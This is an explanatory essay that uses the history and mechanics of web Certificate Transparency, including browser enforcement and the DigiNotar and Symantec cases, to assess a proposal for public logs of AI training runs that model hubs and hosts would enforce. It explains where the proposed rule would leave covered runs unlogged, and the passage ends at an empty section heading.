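# Certificate Transparency as a model for requiring public logs of AI training runs

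## Web certificates, training runs and the problem of a complete record

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public, append-only logs that record website certificates, the small signed files that websites use to prove their identity. Three Google engineers published its specification in 2013, two years after an intruder at a Dutch company made false certificates for Google and other sites. The main browsers now refuse certificates that arrive without signed evidence of logging, which makes a false certificate hard to use in secret, though the logs do not stop anyone from issuing one.

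Under the same arrangement for AI, a developer that trained a large model would record the training in a public log, and companies that distribute or host models would reject any model without proof of an entry. No such rule appears to be in force anywhere. Whether one could work depends a good deal on whether the logs themselves make CT effective or browsers' refusal to accept certificates without proof of logging does.

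### Certificates and the authorities that issue them

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, it receives an encryption key and must check that the key belongs to that site and not to someone intercepting the connection. It does this with a certificate, which binds a domain name, such as google.com, to a public key. A certificate authority (CA) issues and signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking the applicant to publish a random value in the domain's address records.

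The browser also needs a reason to believe the CA. Browser makers therefore ship their software with a list of root certificates, which belong to the authorities they have decided to trust. As transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* explains, a CA keeps the keys behind its root certificates in vault-like facilities and uses them to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys in turn sign the certificates of ordinary websites. The browser follows the signatures upwards until it reaches a root on its list. A certificate that passes this test is a publicly trusted certificate. (A company can also install a root of its own on its own machines, but certificates under that root work only there.)

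A CA on the list can generally issue a certificate for any domain. Even if a bank chooses its CA carefully, browsers will still accept a certificate for the bank's domain from a listed CA the bank has never dealt with, so every site is about as safe as the worst-defended CA on the list.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA). *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the breach, found that the intruder reached DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June and the network that held its CA servers on 1 July, and first succeeded in issuing a false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of and thought it had contained the damage. But it had missed one that covered Google's subdomains. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant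 for Google, until someone posted its contents publicly on 28 August. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

The investigators also found 531 false certificates and could not say how many more existed. DigiNotar had kept its log files on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them, so the absence of suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing had happened. Since nobody could identify all the false certificates, software makers blacklisted every certificate DigiNotar had issued, and the company went bankrupt, as De Tomas Colatin recounts in *DigiNotar (2011)*.

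### How a certificate gets into a log

Google could not see which certificates had been issued in its name, and only the company under suspicion had a record of them. CT puts that record outside the CA's control. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specifies the following procedure.

1. A domain owner asks a CA for a certificate, and the CA checks that the owner controls the domain.
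2. The CA signs a precertificate. This has the contents of the final certificate plus a deliberate defect, the "poison extension", which makes browsers reject it. The precertificate gets round a circularity: the final certificate has to contain the log's receipt, and a log can only give a receipt for something it has received.
3. The CA sends the precertificate to one or more logs. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to a root it accepts, which keeps out spam and fixes who is responsible for the entry. It then returns a log receipt at once. In CT the receipt is called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), and it commits the log to adding the entry within a set period, usually 24 hours.
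4. The CA puts the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner.
5. A browser that visits the site receives the certificate with the receipts inside. It checks the CA's signatures as before, then checks the logs' signatures on the receipts, without contacting the logs. If valid receipts are missing, it refuses the certificate.
6. Monitors read the logs. A monitor is anyone who goes through the new entries in search of some that should not be there, and several companies run monitors that alert domain owners to new certificates in their names.

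This is the usual way to deliver the receipt, though others exist. The CA's signature on a precertificate is binding. Under the specification, a wrongly issued precertificate counts as a wrongly issued certificate, so a CA cannot log a precertificate and then disown it.

Laurie and colleagues write that the logs "do not themselves detect misissued certificates", and leave that to domain owners and other readers. A false certificate with valid receipts will work in a browser until somebody notices it and gets it revoked. CT can shorten the time an attacker has before that happens. The false Google certificate stayed out of public view for weeks. Under CT, it would have been open to inspection within about a day of the log issuing a receipt for it, provided the log published it as promised, but someone would still have had to check the log to find it.

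The way monitors fetch entries has changed since 2013. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, would shut down its logs of the original design on 28 February 2026 and write only to logs with a newer interface. The newer logs still use the same data structure.

### What the tree of hashes proves

DigiNotar's log files were worthless as evidence because an intruder could edit them. A public log has the same weakness unless its readers can detect edits, including edits by the log's own operator. CT makes edits detectable with a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. A hash is a short string of fixed length (256 bits in CT) computed from data of any length. Changing one character of the data produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

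Take a log with four entries, lettered as in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*:

```
          H
        /   \
       C     G
      / \   / \
     A   B D   F
     |   | |   |
     1   2 3   4
```

A, B, D and F are the hashes of the four entries. C is the hash of A and B together, G is the hash of D and F, and H, the tree head, is the hash of C and G. An entry's hash is SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry) and a pair's hash is SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), where ‖ means joining strings end to end. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The log signs H together with the date and the number of entries.

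Suppose someone holds entry 3 and the signed H, and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. They need two more hashes, F and C, which the log supplies as the inclusion proof. They compute D from the entry itself, hash D with F to get G, and hash C with G. If the result equals H, the log contains entry 3 exactly as they hold it. To fake a proof for an entry outside the tree, the log's operator would have to find other values that still lead to H, and the hash function makes that infeasible. With four entries, checking the proof is barely less work than reading the whole log, but the proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles. For a billion entries it takes about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

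An inclusion proof concerns a single tree head, and the log's operator could rewrite old entries and sign a new head. A consistency proof rules this out. Suppose the log had three entries yesterday. Its head was E, the hash of C and D, since the third entry had no partner yet. Today the log has four entries and the head H, and it sends C, D and F to a monitor that kept E. The monitor hashes C with D and gets E, which confirms that yesterday's head was computed from these values. It then hashes D with F to get G, and C with G to get H. Because both heads were computed from the same C and D, the monitor can tell without rereading the first three entries that they are unchanged and in the same order, and that entry 4 comes after them.

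The method depends on people keeping old tree heads and comparing them with one another, because an operator could show different trees to different readers, each consistent with its own past. If two readers find they hold conflicting signed heads for the same log, they have proof of misconduct that the operator cannot deny.

### Training runs and weights

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, often many billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that produces them. The program passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this a very large number of times. Fine-tuning is a further run, usually far smaller, that starts from finished weights and changes how the model behaves. It can add a skill or remove safeguards. One set of weights may therefore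 be the product of several runs by different organisations. Under the proposal, a training record states how the weights were produced: the starting model, the data, the code, the amount of computation, the dates and the place.

Finished weights are files that anyone who holds them can copy. A developer can upload them to a model hub, a website where other people download models to run themselves. It can instead offer hosted access, in which users send requests to a machine that holds the weights and get back only the output. Or it can keep the model for its own staff.

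A run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second per chip, 5,000 chips perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. Regulators like this measure because they can state a threshold in it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also use such a threshold, but note that the size of a run is only sometimes a proxy for the model's risk. A covered run is one above the threshold, which must therefore be logged.

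The threshold cannot go very low. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study only the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. They point out that 100 high-end gaming cards match about 33 AI chips of the same period, so a rule that covered tens of chips would have to police consumer hardware. Much fine-tuning would fall below any threshold high enough to avoid this.

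### Correct declarations and complete ones

If developers entered their training records in a Merkle tree, anyone could prove that a given record was in the log and that nobody had altered it since. These proofs would not show whether the record was true when the developer submitted it, or whether the log was complete, with a record for every covered run. If a developer carries out five covered runs and logs only four, every inclusion and consistency proof will still succeed, and no calculation on the tree head will reveal the fifth run.

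Baker and colleagues build their framework on this division. The first task is to verify that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, by checking that the developer performed the computation it declared and then that the models, data and code have the required properties. The second is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, whether on known machines, in hidden data centres or on large collections of scattered chips. If both checks succeed, all large-scale use complies. But someone who wants to cheat needs only one gap, so the framework is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

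They took the division from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) long verified the nuclear material that states declared, at declared sites, and tacitly assumed that a state's first report was complete. In the early 1990s the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq showed that this assumption could be wrong. Richard Hooper, who managed the reforms that followed, described the "completeness problem" in an article for the IAEA (2003). Inspectors began to compare declarations with other evidence, such as environmental samples taken outside declared sites, import records, satellite images and the operating histories of plants. In South Africa this worked, slowly, because the authorities co-operated. In North Korea co-operation broke down, and when Hooper wrote, the agency could not conclude whether the country's first report was complete. More careful auditing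 of the declared material would not have helped in either country.

Compute accounting is the nearest equivalent in AI to an inventory of nuclear material. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, a verifier tests the register, and the centre then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. A centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours to account for over 90 days. If verified work accounts for 21 million of them, a run that needs 5,000 chips for the whole period, or 10.8 million chip-hours, cannot have taken place there. It may still have taken place in a centre the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to be difficult even at known centres, partly because re-running a sample of the declared work requires machines that both sides trust.

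CT has no such inventory, and nobody inspects CAs for unlogged certificates the way inspectors look for uranium. Laurie and colleagues intended browsers to reject certificates that were absent from the logs, "effectively forcing" CAs to log everything they issued. A CA can still sign a certificate without logging it, but the certificate is then of little use, because its whole purpose is to be accepted by browsers. Model weights don't depend on a second party in this way. They run on any sufficiently powerful machine whose owner is willing to load them, and that owner may be the developer.

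## How browser refusal made certificate logging nearly complete

A CA gains nothing directly from logging. It has to connect its systems to the logs, and each entry gives outsiders a chance to spot its mistakes. Logging benefits domain owners and web users, most of whom don't know the logs exist. CAs log because their customers want certificates that browsers accept without a warning, and will switch to another CA to get them. Under an acceptance rule, a party refuses anything that arrives without a valid log receipt. Google introduced such a rule in Chrome in stages between 2015 and 2018, starting with a very mild penalty.

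### Extended-validation certificates

A CA issuing an extended-validation (EV) certificate checks the legal identity of the organisation behind a site as well as its control of the domain. Chrome used to show that organisation's name next to the web address. From January 2015 it did so only if the certificate came with log receipts. A site without them still loaded, but it looked like any other encrypted site.

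Google had announced the change in September 2013. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) examined the logs and found that most CAs began putting receipts into their EV certificates only in December 2014, the month before the deadline. They already had a published specification and more than a year's notice, so it seems unlikely that many would have started without a deadline.

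Certificates already in use contained no receipts, and their owners would have had to replace them. Google therefore shipped Chrome with an exemption list of EV certificates that had appeared in a log by 1 January 2015. Certificates on the list still had to be logged but didn't need a receipt, so the exemption reduced transparency only slightly. At first the list preserved the company name on more than 70% of connections to EV sites, and a year later on about 7%. Google dropped it in June 2017. The share of EV connections on which Chrome withheld the name never rose above 4%.

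A few CAs did not change how they issued certificates. Verizon's Cybertrust business issued 8,556 of the logged EV certificates between January 2015 and July 2018, and 8,550 of them had no embedded receipts. Stark and colleagues suggest that such certificates may have been used on sites that had few visitors or that Chrome users never visited. If so, Chrome's rule gave those CAs no reason to change, since a browser can pressure a CA only through certificates that its users encounter.

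### The Symantec case

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the large CA Symantec, issued an EV precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google had found it in a Google log and in one run by another CA, DigiCert. The precertificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day. Google blocked its key in Chrome and saw no reason to think users had been at risk.

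Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google staff then searched the logs and, with "a few minutes of work", found several more questionable certificates. They passed these to other browser makers on 6 October, and Symantec audited itself again. On 12 October it announced another 164 certificates, for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, so its first report had covered less than 1% of the total it had now admitted.

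The 2,458 certificates for unregistered domains were the less serious part, because such domains have no visitors to deceive and the industry's rules had allowed these certificates until April 2014. According to *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record of the affair kept by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, Symantec had been issuing test certificates under its publicly trusted roots since 2009. Symantec said that some quality-assurance staff could use old tools to request certificates that nobody reviewed, and that the staff who should have verified requests sometimes skipped steps when a colleague was asking. It dismissed three employees and published three versions of its "Final Report". It also maintained that none of the certificates had left its network, which Mozilla found hard to reconcile with their presence in public logs.

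After the DigiNotar breach, nobody outside the company could check how many false certificates there were. In Symantec's case, outsiders showed within weeks that the company's count was too low, but only because some of the certificates happened to be in the logs. At the time, Chrome required logging only for EV certificates. If Symantec's testers had picked an ordinary certificate for google.com, no browser would have required them to log it. Sleevi wrote that logging the ordinary certificates might have exposed the problem sooner. He announced that from 1 June 2016 every new Symantec certificate would have to meet Chrome's logging policy or risk a warning page, and asked Symantec to explain why it had missed certificates that Google could find.

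More evidence against Symantec followed. In February 2016 Symantec issued a precertificate with SHA-1, an outdated hash function the industry had banned. It seemed at first to argue that a faulty precertificate did not count as a faulty certificate, but later accepted that it did. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs for certificates containing the words "test" or "example" and found about 270 suspicious ones from several CAs. Symantec's own account, *Issue T*, traces 127 of them to CrossCert, a partner company that Symantec had allowed to approve certificates. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and Mozilla noted that Symantec had no process for reviewing these overrides. Symantec later called CrossCert's record keeping "materially deficient".

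The browser makers then agreed to withdraw trust from Symantec's roots in steps. Under Mozilla's schedule, Firefox would start rejecting certificates issued before 1 June 2016 in May 2018, and the rest, with some exceptions, that October. The first group predated Chrome's logging requirement, and presumably went first because outsiders knew least about it. The logs supplied only part of the case against Symantec. Mozilla listed more than a dozen issues, including several that Symantec had reported itself and others that came from audits. But Symantec could not revise the log entries, and Google could act on that evidence without a court or a regulator because it decided which certificates Chrome would accept.

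### All new certificates

In October 2016 Google announced that it would require logging for every new publicly trusted certificate from October 2017. *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) postponed the date by six months, partly so that other browser makers could prepare and log operators could add capacity. *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* (O'Brien, 2018), a notice sent to all CAs in a database that browser makers use, set out the final terms. If a certificate issued after 30 April 2018 lacked the necessary receipts, Chrome would show a full-page warning in place of the site. Scripts and images that a page fetched from a server with such a certificate would fail to load. Certificates from CAs that companies install on their own machines were exempt.

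The notice gave CAs time to find faults. A GlobalSign employee replied that some of the CA's receipts were invalid because its software had ordered certain fields differently in the precertificate and the final certificate. Under the rule, browsers would have rejected those certificates even though GlobalSign had logged them.

Google avoided breaking sites by exempting certificates issued before May 2018, but a dishonest CA could exploit the exemption by backdating an unlogged certificate, because the CA writes the issue date. This gap narrowed as the older certificates expired. For some later decisions, Google has used a date that the CA does not control. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), when Chrome phases out a root, it can keep accepting the root's existing certificates while rejecting new ones, and it tells them apart by the time on the log receipt.

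### What Chrome's users ran into

Stark and colleagues examined whether the rule worked without breaking the web. They measured the share of connections with valid receipts using statistics that Chrome sends to Google unless the user opts out. A smaller group of users had opted in to fuller reports on certificate errors, which included the name of the site and whether the user had gone past the warning. To study the websites themselves, the researchers used records from Google's web crawler for the 10,000 most visited domains and two longer lists, one with almost two million sites. Two researchers also classified 75 discussions of logging errors on Chrome's help forum.

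In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of encrypted connections met Chrome's logging policy, although Chrome required only 15% to do so. The difference shows that browser refusal was not the only reason for logging. Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites for their owners, logged all the certificates it served although no browser required it to, and it accounted for 42.4% of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most visited. Some of the other logging was preparation for the coming deadline. GlobalSign, for example, had begun to put receipts in all its certificates in autumn 2017. Still, the share of connections with receipts had barely changed for much of 2017, and it rose again only as the deadline approached. Voluntary logging by large companies could cover most traffic, but the threat of refusal seems to have been necessary to cover the rest.

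Chrome began to enforce the general rule in late July 2018. In the week ending 2 September, it required compliance on 42.6% of connections because their certificates were new enough or fell under an earlier rule. Of these connections, 99.5% complied, so Chrome blocked only about 2 in every 1,000 connections overall. These figures count connections, so busy sites weigh far more than quiet ones, and certificates that Chrome never encountered are left out. They are therefore a poor guide to the proportion of all certificates that CAs were logging.

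Error reports named 119 websites during a week in early July and 9,649 during the week in September. Of the ten sites that caused the most errors in September, eight belonged to governments. None of the ten sent any receipts, which indicated that their CAs had not yet started logging. Earlier failures had mostly come from a Symantec option that hid part of a domain name from the log and so produced receipts that Chrome rejected.

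Users clicked through the warning 49.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for bypassable certificate errors in general. Some users on the help forum had switched to another browser, where the site still worked. This is a serious weakness in an acceptance rule, because an attacker with an unlogged certificate would reach about half of the targets if they behaved the same way. They might behave differently, since many people in the sample were probably trying to reach a real government site whose CA was late to comply, and were right to think it genuine. The study cannot show how often users would click through during an actual attack. Chrome also doesn't let users bypass certificate errors on sites with certain strict security settings.

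### Why it worked

Stark and colleagues mostly credit the small number of organisations that had to act. When a CA starts putting receipts into its certificates, all its customers comply without doing anything, and most need never know about the change. The researchers contrast this with key pinning, an earlier defence that relied on each site owner to tell browsers which keys to expect. Few owners used it, and they found it difficult to set up correctly. Google later decided to remove it from Chrome.

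Introducing the rule in stages limited the damage from mistakes. When Chrome began enforcing it against Symantec's certificates in 2016, several popular sites stopped working because of the name-hiding option. Logging-related errors made up 1.2% of all certificate errors in the first weeks, then fell to 0.3% about a month later. The same mistake at several CAs at once would have affected many more people.

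Each browser maker sets its own policy, so Google could also change its terms over time. For instance, it could stop accepting new receipts from a faulty log but still honour the old ones, so that site owners did not have to replace certificates because of someone else's error. Checking receipts was also fast, with half of all validations taking 1.1 milliseconds or less.

Six of the study's eight authors worked for Google, and outsiders cannot rerun the measurements that come from Chrome's own data. But the authors acknowledge how much depended on their employer. EV certificates were not widely logged until Chrome penalised those without receipts, and the authors doubt that CT would have spread without large sponsors such as Google and Cloudflare. Going first was also risky for Chrome, because users may blame it if it refuses a site that other browsers open. In autumn 2016, a faulty version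 rejected large numbers of properly logged sites, and one forum user said they had downloaded another browser as a result and were starting to like it. Firefox's developers had meanwhile written code to check receipts but left it switched off for more than a year because it slowed connections.

### The rule today

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now requires two embedded receipts from different logs for a certificate valid for 180 days or less, and three for a longer-lived one. If the server sends the receipts separately, two are enough. In either case, the logs must belong to at least two different operators. To hide a false certificate, an attacker would have to get valid receipts from two organisations and then prevent both from publishing the entry. Chrome previously required one receipt from a log run by Google. Google's *CABF F2F 56 Chrome Browser Update* records that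 Google dropped this requirement with Chrome 100.

At least one of the embedded receipts must come from a log that Chrome still accepts when it checks the certificate. The others may come from logs that have since retired, provided those logs signed the receipts before retiring. This allows a log to close without invalidating the certificates that relied on it.

Google publishes a daily list of the logs that Chrome accepts. If a copy of Chrome has not received a new list for 70 days, it stops enforcing the rule and accepts certificates without receipts. Otherwise it would reject good certificates from logs that had opened since its last update. But this means that people with neglected software, who are probably already more exposed than most, lose this protection too.

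Other browsers have caught up with Chrome since 2018. Apple's rule covers certificates issued from 15 October of that year (DigiCert, 2018). For certificates issued from 21 April 2021, *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* sets the same numbers as Chrome. Certificates valid for up to 180 days need two receipts and longer ones need three, with a cap on how many receipts from one operator count. Apple devices stop enforcing the rule after 60 days without confirmation that the log list is current, according to an Apple employee's reply in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* (Tong, 2026). Firefox now enforces logging too, and *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) sets the same numbers as Chrome and says that Mozilla relies on Chrome's list of logs. Microsoft, which in 2018 had announced no plans to enforce logging, also uses that list in Edge. Firefox and Edge both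 stop enforcing after 70 days, as Chrome does, according to *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (Ayer, 2025). A user who switches from Chrome to avoid a warning will therefore probably see it in the next browser too.

Heavy reliance on one list gives Google considerable control over who can enforce logging. Some makers of other applications had also built Chrome's list into their software without permission, and their applications could break whenever Google changed it. *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* (DeBlasio, 2026) announced that Google would serve these applications a frozen copy. To keep them working as the real logs on it close, Google added two imitation logs and published their private keys. Anyone can use those keys to sign a receipt, so an application that keeps trusting the frozen list will accept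 certificates that nobody has logged.

### From refusal to a duty

Until June 2026, a CA could leave a certificate out of the logs without breaking Chrome's rules. Google did not treat issuing a non-compliant certificate as a violation; the certificate would "simply fail to validate". DigiCert let customers opt out of logging if they wanted to keep their domain names out of public view for reasons of branding, privacy or network security (DigiCert, 2026). An unlogged certificate could still work with programs that checked the CA's signature but did not require receipts.

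Because logging was optional, CAs also did not have to explain their failures. Most logs accept only certificates that expire within a particular six-month period, so CAs must switch to new logs twice a year. In December 2025 Ayer found that 16 CAs had mishandled this switch or the move to the newer type of log. Most had used logs that not all browsers recognised yet, and some or all of the main browsers rejected the certificates. A week after he first raised the problem publicly, 11 of the CAs were still issuing them. A CA that breaks a browser's policy must normally publish an incident report and answer questions about it, and it can lose the browser's trust if it keeps failing. These CAs had broken no policy, and Ayer thought the causes would probably never become public.

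Since 15 June 2026, a new Google policy has required CAs that Chrome trusts to enter every precertificate in at least one log that Chrome accepts before issuing the certificate itself. A CA that fails to meet the policy must publicly disclose the failure as an incident, and Google may restrict its certificates or remove its root from Chrome. Even a small lapse can require a report. Let's Encrypt filed one because it had not added a required sentence about Chrome's policy to its own documents by 15 June (aaron, 2026). DigiCert removed its logging opt-out two weeks before the deadline and told customers who wanted secrecy to move to private certificates, which browsers do not trust by default.

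A CA can fulfill its duty to log by logging a precertificate once, but Chrome will still refuse the certificate if the CA issues it without receipts. Google recommends logging final certificates but does not require it. Read literally, the duty does not cover a certificate for which the CA never made a precertificate, though DigiCert interprets it as covering every public certificate.

Browser refusal alone had brought logging to almost all the connections where Chrome required it, without inspectors or a law. But it worked only on certificates that somebody meant to present to a browser. The others were still a possible danger, because they carried a trusted CA's signature and any software that did not check for receipts would accept them, including a browser with an outdated list. Google closed this gap, at least on paper, with a rule about the CA's conduct. Google can enforce that rule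 because a CA that loses its place in Chrome loses most of the value of its business.

Chrome detects a certificate without receipts as soon as a site presents it, but someone who suspects a CA of failing to log a certificate has to find that certificate first. Google's web crawler may find it on a public site, or auditors may find it in the CA's records during the yearly audits that Google requires. If the certificate is used only by machines inside a company's network, it may expire before anyone outside sees it.

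## The same argument applied to model weights

The reasoning behind Chrome's rule applies to anything that its owner wants someone else to accept, including model weights. Here, a gatekeeper is a party that applies a rule about what to accept. In CT the gatekeeper is a browser, and under the proposal it would be a model hub or a cloud host.

1. Need: every covered run yields weights whose owner needs some gatekeeper's acceptance.
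2. Refusal: every gatekeeper that could meet that need refuses weights without a log receipt.
3. Binding: an owner can get a receipt only by logging a true record of the runs behind the weights.
4. Visibility: everyone sees the same log, and someone reads it.

Conclusion: every covered run is in the log.

The owner of any covered run needs a gatekeeper, the gatekeeper requires a receipt, and the owner can get a receipt only by logging a true record of the run. Without the fourth premise, a log could issue receipts but hide the entries, or publish entries that no one reads. Owners could then satisfy the gatekeepers without anyone else learning of their runs.

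The word "every" in the first two premises makes the argument fragile. An owner can keep a training run out of the log if it can reach a single hub that accepts unlogged weights, or if it runs the weights on its own machines, where no outside gatekeeper checks them.

### Why certificates come close

The argument assumes that whoever holds a certificate needs browsers to accept it. This is true for nearly all certificates, since attackers depend on that acceptance as much as honest sites do. The few exceptions include certificates for machines inside a company.

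Refusal of unlogged certificates is also nearly universal, now that all the main browsers enforce logging. The exceptions are mainly outdated browsers and users who click through the warning.

Binding fits best because the log records the certificate itself, apart from the poison extension and the receipts. To check a receipt, a browser uses the certificate it received to work out what the log should have signed, so a receipt for a different certificate fails.

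The word "true" in the third premise matters little for CT. A false certificate for google.com contains a false statement about who holds a key, and CT is useful because the logs include such certificates along with genuine ones. The log only has to reproduce the certificate exactly. Google can then recognise it as false because Google knows which certificates it requested. Each entry also names a domain, which helps with visibility because the domain's owner has a reason to check the log.

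CT also benefits from the fact that a false certificate can deceive very few people if every browser refuses it. The certificates that escape the logging rule are therefore mostly the ones that do the least harm.

### How weights differ

Model weights differ from certificates because a developer can do harm with a model that no gatekeeper ever sees. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public AI products would miss large disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe research that developers carry out with models they never offer to the public. These activities require chips and electricity, but developers can carry them out without putting the model on a hub.

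The logged object is also different, because a training record is a claim about the past, and the weights contain no readable account of how they were made. Cesarano and Monperrus write in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) that the hash of a weights file authenticates the file but "reveals nothing about the process that produced it". For some ordinary software, an outsider can recompile the published source code and compare the result with the distributed program. But two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines usually give different weights, so Cesarano and Monperrus regard the record made during the run as the only authoritative account of it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes a related distinction between recording where a model's data came from and proving it.

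A log receipt for weights would therefore show only that someone had submitted a record, and that record might be forged. No outsider is in Google's position either, because the people best placed to notice a false training record work for the developer that submitted it.

CT is easier to enforce over time than a rule for weights would be. A browser checks a certificate on each new connection, and the certificate expires. A hub would probably check weights only once, when the developer uploads them, and could do nothing about copies that people had already downloaded. Because weights do not expire, an exemption for models older than the rule would last as long as anyone wanted to use them, and developers might pass off new weights as old ones. A hub could prevent this by exempting only models whose hashes it had logged when the rule began, much as Google did with extended-validation certificates.

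Unlike certificates, weights also change after release. People quantise them, storing the numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory. They merge several models by averaging their weights. In distillation, they train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Each operation produces a new file with a new hash, so the original receipt no longer matches. Gatekeepers would have to either accept a further record that named the parent models or refuse a large share of the files people use. This is why the third premise requires a record of "the runs behind the weights" and not just of the last one. A student model might take little computation to train, yet get most of its abilities from a teacher produced by a very large run.

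### From public models to training runs

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) probably makes the closest published argument. It studies a proposed security processor that would sit with an AI chip and produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done. If developers installed these processors in the data centres where they train their most powerful models, they could attest, when releasing a model, to the amount of computation and data in the training run, the number of parameters, and which safety tests they ran and when. They could publish this information or share it only with particular governments.

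Observers could then check that every publicly available model corresponded to one of the reported runs. If they all did, observers could infer that none came from an unverified run. Aarne and Petrie conclude from this that a significant unverified run is unlikely to have taken place.

The first inference is sound if the model has been correctly matched to its record. For downloadable weights, an observer can hash the file and compare the result with the record. Hosted models are harder to match because users see only their outputs. *Safety cases we can check together* points out that frontier models carry no build identity today, so one product name may refer to different models on different days. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public changelog to explain the difference. Aarne and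 Petrie would prefer to run the hosted model on chips with the same security processors. Failing that, the host could use the weaker protections built into some existing chips, or users could compare the model's behaviour with that of a verified copy. That comparison would give only some confidence, and might well miss a small amount of extra fine-tuning.

The second inference is probabilistic. It also depends on the assumption that developers publish the results of nearly all their large runs, which Aarne and Petrie defend by pointing to the cost of training. They acknowledge that checks in selected data centres cannot rule out runs in others, including secret ones.

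In this scheme, nobody rejects a model that matches no reported run. Observers would learn of the violation, but the model would stay in use until someone acted. An acceptance rule would add an immediate penalty, because hubs and hosts would refuse the model. But the rule would not support the second inference, because neither observers nor gatekeepers would see a model that its developer never publishes.

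### Two conclusions and twenty runs

The four premises together imply that every covered run is in the log. A weaker conclusion, that every publicly offered model has its covered runs in the log, requires less of two premises. The need premise has to hold only for developers who want to reach the public, and the refusal premise only at the hubs and hosts they could use to do so. The binding and visibility premises must hold as fully as before.

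A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose developers carry out 20 covered runs in a year, each run produces a separate model, and nobody logs anything voluntarily. Also assume that every public hub and host applies the rule perfectly and that no record is false.

| What became of the model | Covered runs | Runs in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released to the public | 8 | 8 |
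| Deployed privately to chosen customers | 4 | 0 |
| Used only inside the developer | 3 | 0 |
| Abandoned | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |

The log contains the training runs for all eight public models, so the weak conclusion holds, but the strong conclusion fails because those are only 8 of the 20 runs, or 40%.

An observer who had only the log and the public models could not tell that any runs were missing. The log and the models would be the same if developers had carried out only eight runs and released every model. A perfect match between the two is therefore no evidence about whether the other 12 runs exist. An observer who is confident that they don't exist must be relying on prior beliefs about how often developers keep models private.

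Counting runs may also overstate the log's coverage. If each of the three internal runs used ten times as much computation as each of the other runs, the total would be 47 units, and the eight logged runs would account for 17%. However, a strict reading of the binding premise could add a run that no gatekeeper would otherwise see. If one of the eight public models were the student of an internal model, its record would have to name the teacher, and the log would contain nine runs.

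The share would rise if more parties refused unlogged weights. If private customers also insisted on receipts, the log would contain 12 runs, or 60%. If cloud companies also refused to run unlogged weights, even for the developers, and the developers of the three internal models rented all their machines, it would contain 15, or 75%. The five abandoned runs would still be missing, because no one wants to use their weights, so they never reach a gatekeeper.

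Leaving abandoned runs out of the count would raise the original share to 8 of 15, or 53%. Many of these runs would be plain failures, but a developer might also abandon a model because it behaved dangerously, which outsiders would want to know. The developer might also keep the weights and resume training later. Only a duty to log a run when it starts would cover these cases.

The 99.5% compliance rate that Stark and colleagues measured for CT has a similar limit, because it left out certificates that Chrome never encountered. That mattered little, since the rule protects Chrome's users, who are at risk only from certificates that Chrome does encounter. But people who never use an unlogged model may still be harmed by what its owner does with it.

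Showing that no forbidden training run took place probably has to start with the chips. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), receipts for the work of running a deployed model could show that its training was verified. To rule out forbidden runs, a developer would need receipts for all its workloads, as in the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe. *Verifying Rules on Large-Scale NN Training via Compute Monitoring* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early framework for checking training runs through the chips. As described in *OHGOOD*, a later proposal for a compute-governance body, the chips in Shavit's framework would record snapshots of their work, and an official directory would list who owned them. Without the directory, a verifier could not be confident that a developer had reported all its training.

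### Proposals that contain parts of the argument

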